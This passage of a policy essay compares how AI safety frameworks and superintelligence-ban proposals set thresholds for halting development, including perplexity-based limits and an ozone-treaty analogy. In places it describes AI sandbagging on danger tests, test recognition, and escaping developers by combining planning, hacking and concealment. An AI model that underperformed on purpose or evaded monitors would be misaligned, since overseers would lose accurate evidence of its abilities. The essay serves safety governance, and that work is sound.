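No threshold in the policy automatically stops Anthropic from developing a model. The closest thing is a promise to delay development and deployment as needed until Anthropic can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This promise applies if Anthropic has, or will soon have, a model that can automate AI research, and clear evidence shows that no competitor will have one soon. Other commitments aim to keep Anthropic in line with its own recommendations to the industry when it can be confident that other relevant developers are following them. In cases that its commitments don't cover, Anthropic says it would strongly consider a pause. Anthropic activated part of the policy in November 2026, according to a Financial Times report summarised in Techkoll's *Anthropic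 har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026).

Earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. Anthropic dropped this commitment, reasoning that if only the careful companies paused, the least careful would set the pace of development. GovAI thinks it is better, on balance, for the company to be honest about such constraints than to retain commitments it won't follow. The blogger thezvi objects in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the change broke promises people had relied on when making important decisions.

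Both points seem right, and together they show the limits of using a company's framework to start a halt. If a commitment depends on what competitors are doing, somebody has to find out what that is. OpenAI's framework has a similar clause, which lets OpenAI relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a High or Critical system without comparable ones. OpenAI must announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's, and the change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk.

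### Claude Mythos Preview and a danger outside the list

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would not make its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, generally available. The model was unusually good at finding and exploiting unknown flaws in widely used software. Anthropic gave access to selected organisations so they could repair their systems before attackers had anything similar.

In the system card for Mythos Preview, the technical report that accompanies a new model, Anthropic assessed each threat separately. It concluded that the model fell short of the thresholds for new biological weapons and automated research, but that its cyber abilities justified restricting access. Anthropic did not need a generality score to make this decision, because it did not depend on whether the model outperformed people in most domains or how good it was at accounting.

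Cyberattack is not one of the four thresholds in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, so the policy set no limit on the kind of danger posed by Mythos, the model that Anthropic restricted most publicly. Anthropic restricted it anyway, and thezvi reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, counts the delay among its costly safety decisions. But under a similar policy, a company facing more commercial pressure could have released the same model without crossing any threshold.

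### Weighting abilities by the power they give

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith starts from power rather than from a list of disasters. He says an AI system has "advanced capability" if it outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that, when done at an advanced level, give significant power in today's world. His examples include scientific research, engineering, persuasion, and business, military and political strategy.

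Carlsmith's definition of advanced capability differs from a generality threshold in two ways. A system needs to excel only at "some set" of tasks and can fail at everything else. It must also outperform the best people at those tasks, whereas the ten-domain AGI Score uses a well-educated adult as its standard. By Carlsmith's definition, a system that was brilliant only at military strategy would have far more advanced capability than one that was mediocre at every job.

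The definition also covers abilities that a list of weapons leaves out. A system that could outmanoeuvre any company or government in negotiation could make its owners very powerful, even if it never helped anyone build a bomb. Anthropic's threshold for automated research partly follows the same reasoning, since it covers research that could quickly disrupt the global balance of power.

It is hard to decide how much power is "significant" and who gets it. Power is relative, so the value of an ability depends on who else has it. If only one group has an AI that can break into almost any computer, it gains an enormous advantage, but that advantage shrinks if every bank and government uses the same AI to repair flaws. A weight based on power can therefore fall as an ability spreads, much as a weight based on wages falls when work gets cheaper. Because these weights change over time, both "today's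 world" and "most economically valuable work" need a date.

Hendrycks and colleagues make the idea more concrete by defining several types of AI that matter strategically, separately from AGI. Four of them could serve as items in an any-one rule:

- **Pandemic AI** can design and produce new infectious pathogens that could cause a pandemic.
- **Cyberwarfare AI** can plan and carry out complex campaigns against critical infrastructure, such as power grids.
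- **Self-sustaining AI** can operate indefinitely without people, acquire resources and defend its existence.
- **Recursive AI** can do all the research and development needed to create much more advanced AI without human input.

The first two are dangerous because of the harm they could do directly, and the other two because of the power they could gain. Hendrycks and colleagues say any of the four could arrive before or after AGI. For example, a well-educated adult can't design a pandemic virus, so a system could reach 100% on the AGI Score without being able to design one either. A specialised system could learn to design one while still failing the memory tests.

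### How the ozone treaty adds up different harms

The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, uses graded weights. Its drafters had to combine things that are not equally harmful, the same problem that arises in AI safety frameworks. Dozens of industrial chemicals destroy ozone, and a tonne of one can do many times as much damage as a tonne of another.

The treaty gives each substance an ozone-depleting potential, which compares the ozone lost from releasing a given mass of it with the loss from the same mass of CFC-11, a gas once common in refrigeration and foam. CFC-11 has a value of 1. Under Article 3, a country multiplies the quantity of each substance by its potential and adds up the results within each group of substances:

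E = Σ mᵢ × oᵢ

Here mᵢ is the quantity in tonnes and oᵢ is the ozone-depleting potential. Annex A of the treaty gives oᵢ as 3 for halon-1211 and 10 for halon-1301, two gases used to put out fires. Suppose a country makes 100 tonnes of halon-1211 and 20 tonnes of halon-1301.

| Substance | Tonnes produced | Ozone-depleting potential | Weighted amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halon-1211 | 100 | 3 | 300 |
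| Halon-1301 | 20 | 10 | 200 |
| **Total** | **120** | | **500** |

Halon-1301 is 17% of the tonnage but 40% of the total that counts towards the limit. A country could reduce its total by 100 by making either 10 fewer tonnes of halon-1301 or about 33 fewer tonnes of halon-1211.

A country can make that kind of exchange only within a group. Halons and the main CFCs have separate limits, so a country can't offset extra halon by making less CFC. The Montreal Protocol is compensatory within each group but follows something like an any-one rule between groups, because a country breaks the treaty if it exceeds any one limit.

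Governments, not chemical companies, make the final decision on the weights. The treaty requires its members to review their controls at least every four years, using the work of expert panels. The members can then change the ozone-depleting potential assigned to a substance by consensus or, if they can't reach one, by a two-thirds vote that includes a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the others. The change binds every member. Adding a new substance is harder because it requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it.

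The weights don't have to be exact. The 2010 *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion*, published by the World Meteorological Organization and other bodies, estimated weights of 7.9 for halon-1211 and 15.9 for halon-1301, well above the treaty's 3 and 10. Under the treaty's weights, a country could give up 10 tonnes of halon-1301 and make 33 more tonnes of halon-1211 without increasing its weighted total. By the newer estimates, that switch would add about 260 weighted tonnes and remove only 159. Such errors matter while countries are choosing between substances, but much less once the limit for the whole group is zero, as it has been for halons in developed countries since 1994, apart from essential uses.

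### Whether AI has a common measure of harm

The ozone treaty's weighted sum works because all the substances destroy ozone in much the same way, by carrying chlorine or bromine into the upper atmosphere. Scientists can measure the loss, and the damage from two substances is roughly the sum of the damage from each. A molecule also has the same effect whoever releases it.

AI harms don't share a physical unit like this. OpenAI's definition of severe harm uses two units, people and dollars. If "thousands" of people means 2,000 and "hundreds of billions" means $200 billion, the definition equates one death or grave injury with $100 million of damage. If "thousands" means 9,000, the figure falls to about $22 million. A graded sum would need an exchange rate, which OpenAI does not propose. It would also need a value for permanent loss of control over AI, which might not kill anyone at first.

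The ozone treaty treats two kinds of harm separately. In 2016 its members agreed to limit HFCs, refrigerants that do almost no damage to ozone but warm the climate. They weighted these gases by global warming potential, so a tonne of HFC-134a counts as 1,430 tonnes of carbon dioxide. Because HFCs got their own limit, nobody had to decide how much ozone loss was as bad as a given amount of warming. AI regulators could similarly measure cyberattack risk by damage in dollars and biological weapons risk by expected deaths, with a limit for each.

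It is also unclear what would count as a quantity of AI. A tonne of halon can escape only once, but a company can run a million copies of a model, and a stolen model can spread without limit. The harm from each copy depends on who uses it, what protections they have to get past and how well the targets defend themselves. A weight for hacking ability would therefore change as targets such as hospitals updated their software.

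In November 2026 OpenAI proposed a different kind of common measure. Its *People must remain in control of the future*, whose authors include OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, argues for limits on how far superintelligence exceeds human ability. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI favours basing those limits on perplexity, together with other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. At a perplexity of 10, the model does as well on average as if it had narrowed the next piece of text down to ten equally likely options.

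Perplexity gives a single number for any language model, but it measures ability, not harm. In the ozone treaty's sum, it would be closer to the tonnes than to the ozone-depleting potentials. Two models could have the same perplexity, one because it had learned more law and the other because it had learned more virology. InfoCom reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity values are also hard to compare between companies and miss gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders can't check OpenAI's figures because those figures come from the company's internal code.

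Partial measures of AI harm exist within some categories, but no measure can yet combine biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control into one total. This is a reason to set a separate limit for each danger.

### Dangers that nobody listed

An any-one rule gives zero weight to anything outside the list, and the existing lists disagree about what belongs on them.

| Danger | OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | Hendrycks and colleagues' types |
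|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Tracked | Two thresholds | Pandemic AI |
| Cyberattack | Tracked | No threshold | Cyberwarfare AI |
| Automated AI research | Tracked | Threshold | Recursive AI |
| Surviving and gaining resources without people | Research only | No threshold | Self-sustaining AI |
| Sabotage by a trusted AI system | Research only | Threshold | Not listed |
| Mass persuasion | Removed in 2025 | No threshold | Not listed |

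OpenAI doesn't use the same list in all its documents. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* sets risk tiers for harmful manipulation and loss of control as well as for cyber offence and weapons of mass destruction. A model could therefore reach a risk tier under this framework because of its skill at manipulation without reaching any limit in the other document.

A longer list would cover more dangers, but each new item needs a limit and a reliable test, and makes a mistaken halt more likely. If ten independent tests each have a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. OpenAI's requirement that a danger be measurable keeps out items that lack a reliable test, but it also leaves out real dangers that are hard to measure.

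Another answer is to keep the list and add a general threshold as a backstop. The any-one rule would cover the dangers people have foreseen, and a broad score would catch systems so capable that nobody could be confident of having foreseen all their dangers. The general threshold could be fairly high, because the list would already cover pathogen design. Research Categories are a less demanding safeguard that companies can use to study a danger before they have a good test for it.

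### Loss of control as a combination of abilities

Loss of control is harder to list than a weapon because no single skill produces it. An AI system that escaped its developers would probably need to plan over long periods, break into computers, hide what it was doing and get money or computing power. A system could be below the limit for each of these skills and still be dangerous because it has all of them.

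OpenAI recognises part of this problem. It warns in its framework that a model with strong cyber skills that can act alone for long periods could get past the safeguards and monitoring OpenAI relies on to manage every other risk. If a model has long-range autonomy and reaches High or Critical in any tracked category, OpenAI must report on its safeguards against misalignment. Anthropic instead lists the combination as a separate item, as in its threshold for sabotage.

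Such an item needs a different formula from the list as a whole. Someone who needs every ingredient is limited by the weakest one, so the score for a combination should be its minimum. Across dangers, one is enough, so the rule should take the maximum:

D = the highest, over all listed dangers, of the lowest score among that danger's ingredients.

A halt begins when D reaches the limit. The invented scores below, out of 100, show what happens when a developer greatly improves a system's planning.

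| Ingredient of loss of control | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking into computers | 90 | 90 |
| Hiding its actions | 80 | 80 |
| Planning over long periods | 30 | 80 |
| **Average** | **67** | **83** |
| **Lowest score** | **30** | **80** |

The lowest score correctly reflects that the first system can't complete the plan. But like the geometric mean of the ten AGI domains, it can jump after a single advance, here by 50 points. Officials should therefore also track each skill separately and treat two high scores out of three as a warning. The lowest score can also understate the risk, because a person or another AI system might supply the missing skill.

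Carlsmith's analysis has a similar structure. He worries most about systems that have advanced capability, can make and carry out plans, and understand reasonably well how power would help them achieve their goals. Advanced capability alone does not make a system likely to seek power. A threshold that counted only advanced skills would therefore measure what a system could do with power, but not whether it could act strategically to get it.

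### How disputed estimates change the weights

Expected harm is very sensitive to guesses about how likely rare events are. Suppose experts agree that AI help with hacking adds a 5% chance each year of an attack that kills 10,000 people, which is 500 expected deaths a year. They also agree that AI help with pathogens could cause an epidemic that kills 10 million, but they disagree about how much it adds to the chance of one.

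| Added yearly chance of the epidemic | Expected deaths per year | Weight on pathogen design | Weight on cyberattack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 10 | 2% | 98% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 | 67% | 33% |
| 1 in 100 | 100,000 | 99.5% | 0.5% |

These numbers are invented, but people could plausibly disagree this much about an event that has never happened. By comparison, the treaty's figure for halon-1211 is within a factor of three of the later estimate. With AI, each side could make a defensible guess that gives almost any weights it wants.

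An any-one rule depends less on the estimate of how likely a harm is. The experts in the table could all agree that an epidemic that kills 10 million people belongs on the list, even if one thinks it is ten thousand times as likely as another does. They would still argue about how good a model has to be at pathogen design before a halt begins, but a low estimate would no longer reduce the weight on pathogens almost to zero.

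However, the rule treats a remote danger the same as a likely one once both are on the list, which can be wasteful if halts are very expensive. OpenAI's requirement that a route to harm be plausible removes the most far-fetched cases, but it does not distinguish a one-in-a-hundred chance from a one-in-a-million chance.

### Companies that set and revise their own limits

A company that writes its own limits can change them when they become inconvenient. Before April 2025, OpenAI said it would not release any model with more than a "medium risk". Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI changed this policy in the update that produced its present framework, and that safety experts were divided over the new version. OpenAI said it dropped the "low" and "medium" levels because it had not used them in its practical work.

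Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists updated thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons among the changes since the previous report.

Some revision is necessary. In 2025 OpenAI expected to update its framework before any model reached Critical, since nobody then knew what safeguards such a model would need. In August 2026, with one of its models close to that level, OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had to go beyond the current framework. Refusing to change the rules after learning about a new danger would be worse. The ozone treaty also provides for changes to its figures, and it still works as a rule because the companies that make the chemicals can't change them.

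Anthropic concedes much of this point in its policy, which describes outside governance of all the leading developers as probably the best way to carry out its recommendations. Within the company, the chief executive and a designated safety officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Since April, Anthropic has also let the trust request outside review of Risk Reports and approve the choice of reviewers. These powers are a real check, but the trust is part of Anthropic's own governance structure.

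By December, Amodei had gone further and proposed mandatory testing by government agencies or licensed outside organisations, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. Under his proposal, regulators could block both commercial releases and internal training. This would make AI regulation more like the ozone treaty, under which governments decide what producers may do. OpenAI's November proposal also asks companies to prove that their safeguards are adequate before their models pass a set limit, but InfoCom notes that it leaves open how to enforce this.

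### When danger tests understate ability

Even a well-chosen limit fails if the tests miss what a model can do. OpenAI treats every test result as a lower bound, because better tools and prompting methods often get more out of a model later. Its testers use the model's most capable settings, the best available supporting software, and a version that rarely refuses dangerous requests, since a low score might otherwise reflect only refusals rather than a lack of ability.

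The model itself might also deliberately underperform, which AI researchers call sandbagging. This would be easier for a model that could tell when it was being tested. Anthropic's August report lists among its limitations that models might have stronger hidden abilities, and might recognise tests more often, than the company believes. It adds that relevant abilities could change suddenly as models get larger.

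General benchmarks can also understate a model's ability, but developers try hard to get the best performance on them because high scores in mathematics or office work attract customers. A developer benefits from a low score on a danger test that could stop its work, so danger tests need independent testers more than general ones do. Outside reviewers can also dispute a company's method without rejecting its conclusion. According to thezvi's summary of METR's response to an Anthropic Risk Report, METR questioned the methodology but affirmed that the risk was low.

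A safety margin can make up for part of the shortfall. If a model becomes dangerous at a true score of 80 and testers might miss up to a quarter of its ability, the halt should begin at a measured score of 60. Some halts would start too early, because the model's true score was also 60. A margin also fails if a model hides nearly all of its ability, since no reasonable limit would be low enough.

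Developers can instead treat a model as dangerous until they have good evidence that it isn't. OpenAI did something like this for Astra when it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it "cannot rule out" the Critical level, more than three weeks before it was confident enough to assign that rating. Under such a rule, a poor test leads to more caution, which gives developers a reason to improve their tests.

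## Proposed halts on superintelligence and the dangers they name

Company safety frameworks set a separate limit for each of several particular dangers. Most proposals to ban superintelligence start instead from a system that outperforms people at nearly everything, and they link that system to many dangers. This difference affects how much the domain weights matter and how late a halt would come.

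### Bans on building superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, published the Statement on Superintelligence. Its signatories, who include the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". They would lift the prohibition only once there is strong public support and a broad scientific consensus that developers can build superintelligence safely and controllably. The dangers they list include economic obsolescence, lost civil liberties, threats to national security and human extinction.

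This standard is much higher than the one in most definitions of AGI. The system has to beat the best person at each task, not a typical adult, and by a wide margin. The signatories don't rank the tasks, so the closest weighting scheme is equal weighting with a required share, q, near 100%.

The draft treaty with a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose researchers expect superintelligence to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with current methods. They define superintelligence as AI with superhuman cognitive performance sufficient to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. This definition weights abilities purely by risk. An ability counts only if it contributes to that outcome, so a system could meet the definition and still be bad at everything else.

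Nobody could safely test whether a system meets MIRI's definition of superintelligence, so the treaty limits the computation used in training instead. The limit is 10²⁴ FLOP for a whole training run and 10²³ FLOP for post-training, in which developers teach a finished base model to follow instructions, reason or use tools. The treaty treats any unauthorised training above these limits as an attempt to build superintelligence. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4's training took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, twenty times the limit for a whole run. The treaty would therefore prohibit new models that fall well short of its own definition of superintelligence.

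Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, proposes two computing limits in his essay *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He would cap training at 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousand times MIRI's limit, and running speed at 10²⁰ FLOP per second. He worries about loss of control, extreme concentration of power and AI that replaces people instead of helping them. In his view, these dangers come from systems that combine high intelligence, generality and autonomy. A program that predicts the shapes of proteins can be highly intelligent without being general or autonomous, and Aguirre wants developers to keep building tools like that.

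Requiring all three properties works like taking the lowest of three scores, since strength in two can't make up for weakness in the third. Generality, one of the three, still raises the question of weights, because somebody has to decide how many domains make a system "general". The computing cap lets officials act without answering that question. System A, the pathogen designer described earlier, would fall outside the combined definition because it is narrow, and Aguirre would deal with such systems through safety rules and legal liability.

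In the United States, Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban superintelligent AI permanently. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026), Casar describes the target as "AI too powerful for humans to control". No fixed list of domains could express this danger, because whether people can control a system depends on the tools they have as well as on the system's abilities.

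### Why weights matter at "most" and hardly at "essentially all"

How much the weights matter depends on the required share, q. Seven of GDPval's 44 occupations earn more than half of the pay, so if q is 50%, the choice between weighting by pay and counting occupations equally can decide the result for systems that master anywhere from seven to 37 of the 44.

If q is 99%, the two schemes still give different results, but only for systems that can already do almost everything. Counting occupations equally requires a system to pass in all 44, because each is worth 2.3%. Weighting by pay lets it fail in occupations whose combined pay is less than $30 billion, or 1% of the total. A system that failed only as an editor and a concierge would score 95.5% by count and 99.7% by pay.

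To pass a threshold of q, a system can fail only domains whose combined weight is no more than 1 − q. As q rises, every scheme allows less failure, so the schemes differ less in which systems they pass. Very uneven weights are an exception. If pathogen design had a weight of 45%, a system that mastered everything else would score only 55%.

Campaigners who can't agree on weights might therefore prefer to say "essentially all". But dangerous abilities may arrive long before the last ordinary one. Suppose a list has ten domains, and AI masters each at a random time over the next ten years, independently of the others. On average, it masters the first after 0.9 years, the sixth after 5.5 and the last after 9.1. If pathogen design is one of the ten, AI masters it after five years on average, about four years before it masters all ten and the halt begins.

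The wait would be shorter if abilities arrived together. But once AI can do most AI research, the remaining gaps might close within months, leaving officials little time between a score that looked safe and a system that outperformed them at everything. Such a system could also understand the tests better than the people running them.

The Superintelligence Statement seeks to prohibit the development of superintelligence, not to stop after somebody has built it. But a ban on development requires deciding which training runs might lead to superintelligence, so both MIRI and Aguirre fall back on computation as the criterion.

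### OpenAI's proposed limits

OpenAI's proposal of 30 November 2026 would allow superintelligence under two principles set out by Altman and Brockman. The first would limit how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people, and the limits could rise as safety techniques improve and people become more capable. The second would require developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds.

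The main danger they describe is loss of control. They argue that humans might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI, one that shares its developers' goals, if it were vastly beyond human understanding. They write that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future, and that every leading developer should commit to the same.

The proposal would use perplexity, which OpenAI calls "our closest approximation of model IQ", and other evaluations to determine when a developer must stop. Permission to go past the first threshold would depend mainly on monitorability, meaning how well people can follow what a model is doing. OpenAI chose this criterion because more capable models have been harder to monitor.

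In symbols, a developer could continue training if

L > L₁ or M ≥ m.

Here L is the model's log-perplexity, which falls as the model improves, and L₁ is the agreed limit. M is a measure of monitorability, and m is the required standard. The other evaluations would add further conditions. OpenAI gives no value for L₁ or m and doesn't name the other evaluations.

Monitorability isn't a human skill, so we can't weight it by wages, but it could vary between domains. Suppose a monitor catches 99% of a model's attempted sabotage in accounting and only 50% in programming. The average is about 75%, but a model could do its damage in programming. For this danger, m should apply to the domain where monitoring is weakest.

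In a post on X, reported in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman said he expects monitorability and alignment to limit progress in the near term. Later, he said, society will have to decide how much smarter than people it is comfortable letting AI become. Perplexity is a poor measure for that decision because it has no useful human reference point. Shlegeris and colleagues found in 2022 that people predict the next piece of text worse than even a small version of GPT-3. By that measure, AI overtook people years ago, when it was still much worse than them at most work.

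### Perplexity is a weighted average

Language models divide text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and assign a probability to each possible next token. The loss on one token is −ln(q), where q is now the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A confident correct prediction has a loss near zero, and a confident mistake has a large one. Over a test of N tokens, the average loss and the perplexity are

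L = −(1/N) × Σ ln(qₜ) and perplexity = e^L.

The average loss L is therefore the logarithm of perplexity, or log-perplexity. If we group the tokens by field, the same average becomes

L = w₁L₁ + w₂L₂ + … + wₙLₙ,

where Lᵢ now stands for the average loss on field i and wᵢ for that field's share of the tokens. This is the same weighted sum as in a generality threshold, except that a lower result is better. The weight of a field is simply how much of the test text is about it. Whoever assembles the text chooses the weights, perhaps without meaning to.

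Suppose a model has a loss of 2 in every field on a test, and virology makes up 2% of the text. A new model halves the loss on virology and matches the old one in every other field. The average loss becomes 0.98 × 2 + 0.02 × 1, or 1.98, and perplexity falls from 7.39 to 7.24. A model with 1% lower loss in every field would get the same score, so an inspector who saw only the average couldn't tell a large advance in virology from a slight general improvement.

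Inspectors could publish the loss for each field and set separate limits, so that crossing the limit in any one field would be enough to cross the perplexity threshold. Some kinds of text are more predictable than others, so a loss of 1 might be excellent on conversation and poor on computer code. Inspectors would therefore have to compare a model's loss in each field with an earlier model's loss in the same field.

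### Pachocki's scores and the text behind them

Pachocki makes the case for perplexity in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November 2026. He describes AI development as building a large computer, training a base model on it to predict text, and then using other techniques to bring out abilities the model already has. He thinks pretraining, the first stage of training, creates most of the intelligence, and perplexity measures its progress. Ordinary benchmarks go out of date as models master them, but OpenAI has tracked perplexity for years.

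The essay links several levels of log-perplexity with new abilities. The table converts them to perplexity, assuming natural logarithms, and to the typical probability (a geometric mean) that the model assigns to the correct next token.

| Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability | Abilities Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 2.69 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
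| About 0.91 (GPT-4) | 2.48 | 40% | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.80 | Below 2.23 | Above 45% | Major advances in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| About 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% | Solutions to open problems in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | About 50% | Unknown |

The typical probability rises by about ten percentage points between a chatbot and a system that solves open mathematical problems. Pachocki stresses that nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which score, and he expects more "transformative capabilities" in the lowest range without knowing what they will be. This unpredictability is a strong reason to watch the number, but it also makes setting a limit for any particular danger hard.

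He proposes that developers agree not to cross shared limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. His example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which look for signs of misbehaviour in the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. He expects today's alignment checks to become less reliable and models to get better at recognising tests.

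The essay does not propose a shared test text. The scores are for OpenAI's internal codebase, which Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* describes as a fixed snapshot that OpenAI kept out of training. Almost all the weight is therefore on one company's software, with practically none on virology or persuasion.

Pachocki says he chose this text because OpenAI relies on it most to judge its own progress. He believes developers can find ways to compare their base models if they commit to transparency. He concedes that code is a poor measure of the general ability of GPT-2 and GPT-3, given what OpenAI trained them on. A future model trained mainly on biology might likewise predict OpenAI's code badly and still be very dangerous.

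### Criticism of perplexity as a limit

O'Shei (2026), in *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate*, raises the technical objection that perplexity depends on how a model divides text into tokens. Suppose two models predict the same 1,000 characters equally well, each with a total loss of 200. One divides them into 250 tokens with an average loss of 0.8, and the other into 200 tokens with an average loss of 1.0, so their perplexities are 2.23 and 2.72. This objection is easy to meet, because dividing the total loss by the number of characters gives 0.2 for both. It is much harder to settle which text to use, because that choice determines how much weight each domain gets.

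The most damaging objection is that perplexity captures little of the progress made after pretraining. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi (2026) notes that OpenAI's figures show little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. Nearly all the progress between them came from post-training and from teaching models to reason at length. GPT-4.5, a larger model from early 2025, scored about as well as the much later GPT-5.5. A limit set just short of GPT-4.5's score would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed GPT-5.2, even though only GPT-5.2 is a reasoning model.

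This weakness is probably why OpenAI wants other evaluations alongside perplexity. MIRI's separate limit on post-training is an attempt to close the same gap.

The flat stretch in OpenAI's figures could be partly an artefact. Thezvi mentions a concern that the scores might not correct for a change of tokens after GPT-4, and reports that the philosopher Toby Ord is suspicious of the whole graph's shape. Thezvi doubts that Ord is right but says OpenAI admits it used only a small amount of test text.

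*Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong (2026)* finds that perplexity can also favour the less accurate of two models, because greater confidence improves a model's score only if accuracy rises enough to match. Suppose two models answer the same yes-or-no questions. Model A is right 80% of the time and always gives its answer a probability of 70%. Model B is right 85% of the time but always gives its answer a probability of 99%. Model A's perplexity is 1.69 and Model B's is 2.01, so the less accurate model gets the better (lower) score.

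A developer close to the limit could deliberately worsen its model's score by making the model overconfident, without changing any of its answers. Inspectors could correct for this by adjusting the model's confidence before they calculate the score. Reducing Model B's confidence to 85% lowers its perplexity to 1.53.

Some text is inherently unpredictable, so loss also has a floor above zero, and nobody knows where it is. If the floor for OpenAI's code were 0.60, going from 0.76 to 0.68 would remove half the loss that any model could remove. If it were 0.30, the same change would remove only 17%. Pachocki expects smaller improvements to bring larger gains in intelligence near the floor, so limits spaced evenly in perplexity could allow increasingly large jumps in ability.

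O'Shei would replace perplexity with tests of what a model does in an isolated environment, such as whether it completes tasks and stays within its permissions. These tests measure the danger more directly, but testers can run them properly only once a model is fairly complete, whereas a developer can track perplexity throughout pretraining and stop partway.

A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus, writing on X in a personal capacity, said perplexity is a much better basis for limits than computation alone, because much of the acceleration in AI research comes from using computation more efficiently, which a FLOP count misses. Ajeya Cotra, also of METR, called perplexity a natural metric for limits. Thezvi, who quotes both, supports publishing perplexity figures even if they can't be compared between companies at first, because changes within one family of models are informative by themselves.

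Perplexity looks useful as an early warning that a new base model needs careful testing, but it is too insensitive to individual fields and to post-training to be the only trigger for a halt.

### Which weighting fits which danger

The proposals name four broad kinds of danger, and each calls for a different rule.

| Danger | What would make it possible | Rule that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse in one field | High ability in that field | Any-one rule with a limit for each field |
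| Loss of control | Several abilities together, and weak monitoring | Lowest score among the abilities, plus a monitoring test |
| Self-accelerating AI research | High ability in AI research | Nearly all the weight on AI research |
| Loss of economic and political influence | AI that can replace people across much of paid work | Wage weights from a fixed year |

Neither an "essentially all" threshold nor an average over a large body of text works for misuse, because the dangerous field is too small a part of the whole. Amodei (2026) emphasizes safeguards instead, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that whether someone can use a model for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on the safeguards its developer builds and how the developer tests them. This argument supports a separate limit for each field, since safeguards against pathogen design do little to prevent hacking.

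OpenAI's monitoring condition fits the risk of loss of control well, because a system is more dangerous when nobody can tell what it is doing. Perplexity on code fits that risk less well, because it doesn't directly measure deception or long-term planning.

OpenAI's choice of text makes most sense for the danger of self-accelerating research, because a model that predicts an AI company's code unusually well is likely to be useful for writing more of it. Pachocki worries most about AI that does algorithmic research on pretraining, which could bring a rapid series of advances as soon as 2027. He attributes the steep improvement of 2026 mostly to long-term investments in research and computing, and to a lesser extent to automation, but he reports that AI has made "meaningful design contributions" to OpenAI's most recent models.

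Amodei would slow this process without measuring ability. According to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*, he proposes a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days to stop a model from moving on to its own successor without human involvement. A 90-day wait before each generation helps build the next would limit development to about four generations a year, however fast the research becomes, and a 60-day wait would limit it to about six. Anthropic has adopted an experimental 14-day wait, which by itself would allow up to 26 generations a year.

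A waiting period doesn't require weighting domains, but it doesn't limit how large each step is. Amodei would give regulators the power to block models, which could limit the size of steps because it would apply past certain capability thresholds. He opposes a general pause, which Common Dreams quotes him as calling "both infeasible and undesirable".

### Losing influence without a takeover

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, describes how people could lose control of their future without any AI system seizing it. Companies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on those people. A company needs workers and customers, and a government needs taxpayers and soldiers. If AI can replace people in these roles, institutions have less reason to respond to human needs, even if every AI system does what its owner asks.

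The losses can reinforce one another. A company that needs few workers has more to spend on lobbying for favourable laws, and a government that gets most of its revenue from such companies has more reason to listen to them than to voters. Kulveit and colleagues compare such governments to states funded by oil, which depend less on taxing their citizens. They argue that the result could be permanent.

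Economic weights suit this danger because pay is one of the main ways people's work gives them influence. If a government gets 60% of its revenue from taxes on pay, and AI takes over work that earns half of all pay, 30% of the revenue no longer depends on workers. It makes little difference whether those workers were nurses or a smaller number of lawyers, as long as their total pay and tax rate are the same. The losses add up across occupations, as a wage-weighted sum assumes.

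The harm from a pathogen doesn't add up that way. A government could infer a good deal about people's bargaining power from a wage-weighted score of 50%, but almost nothing about the risk of an epidemic.

The wages should come from a fixed year, because people don't regain lost influence when employers stop paying for their old work. But displaced workers who found equally well-paid jobs would keep much of their influence, so officials should also track the share of national income that goes to workers.

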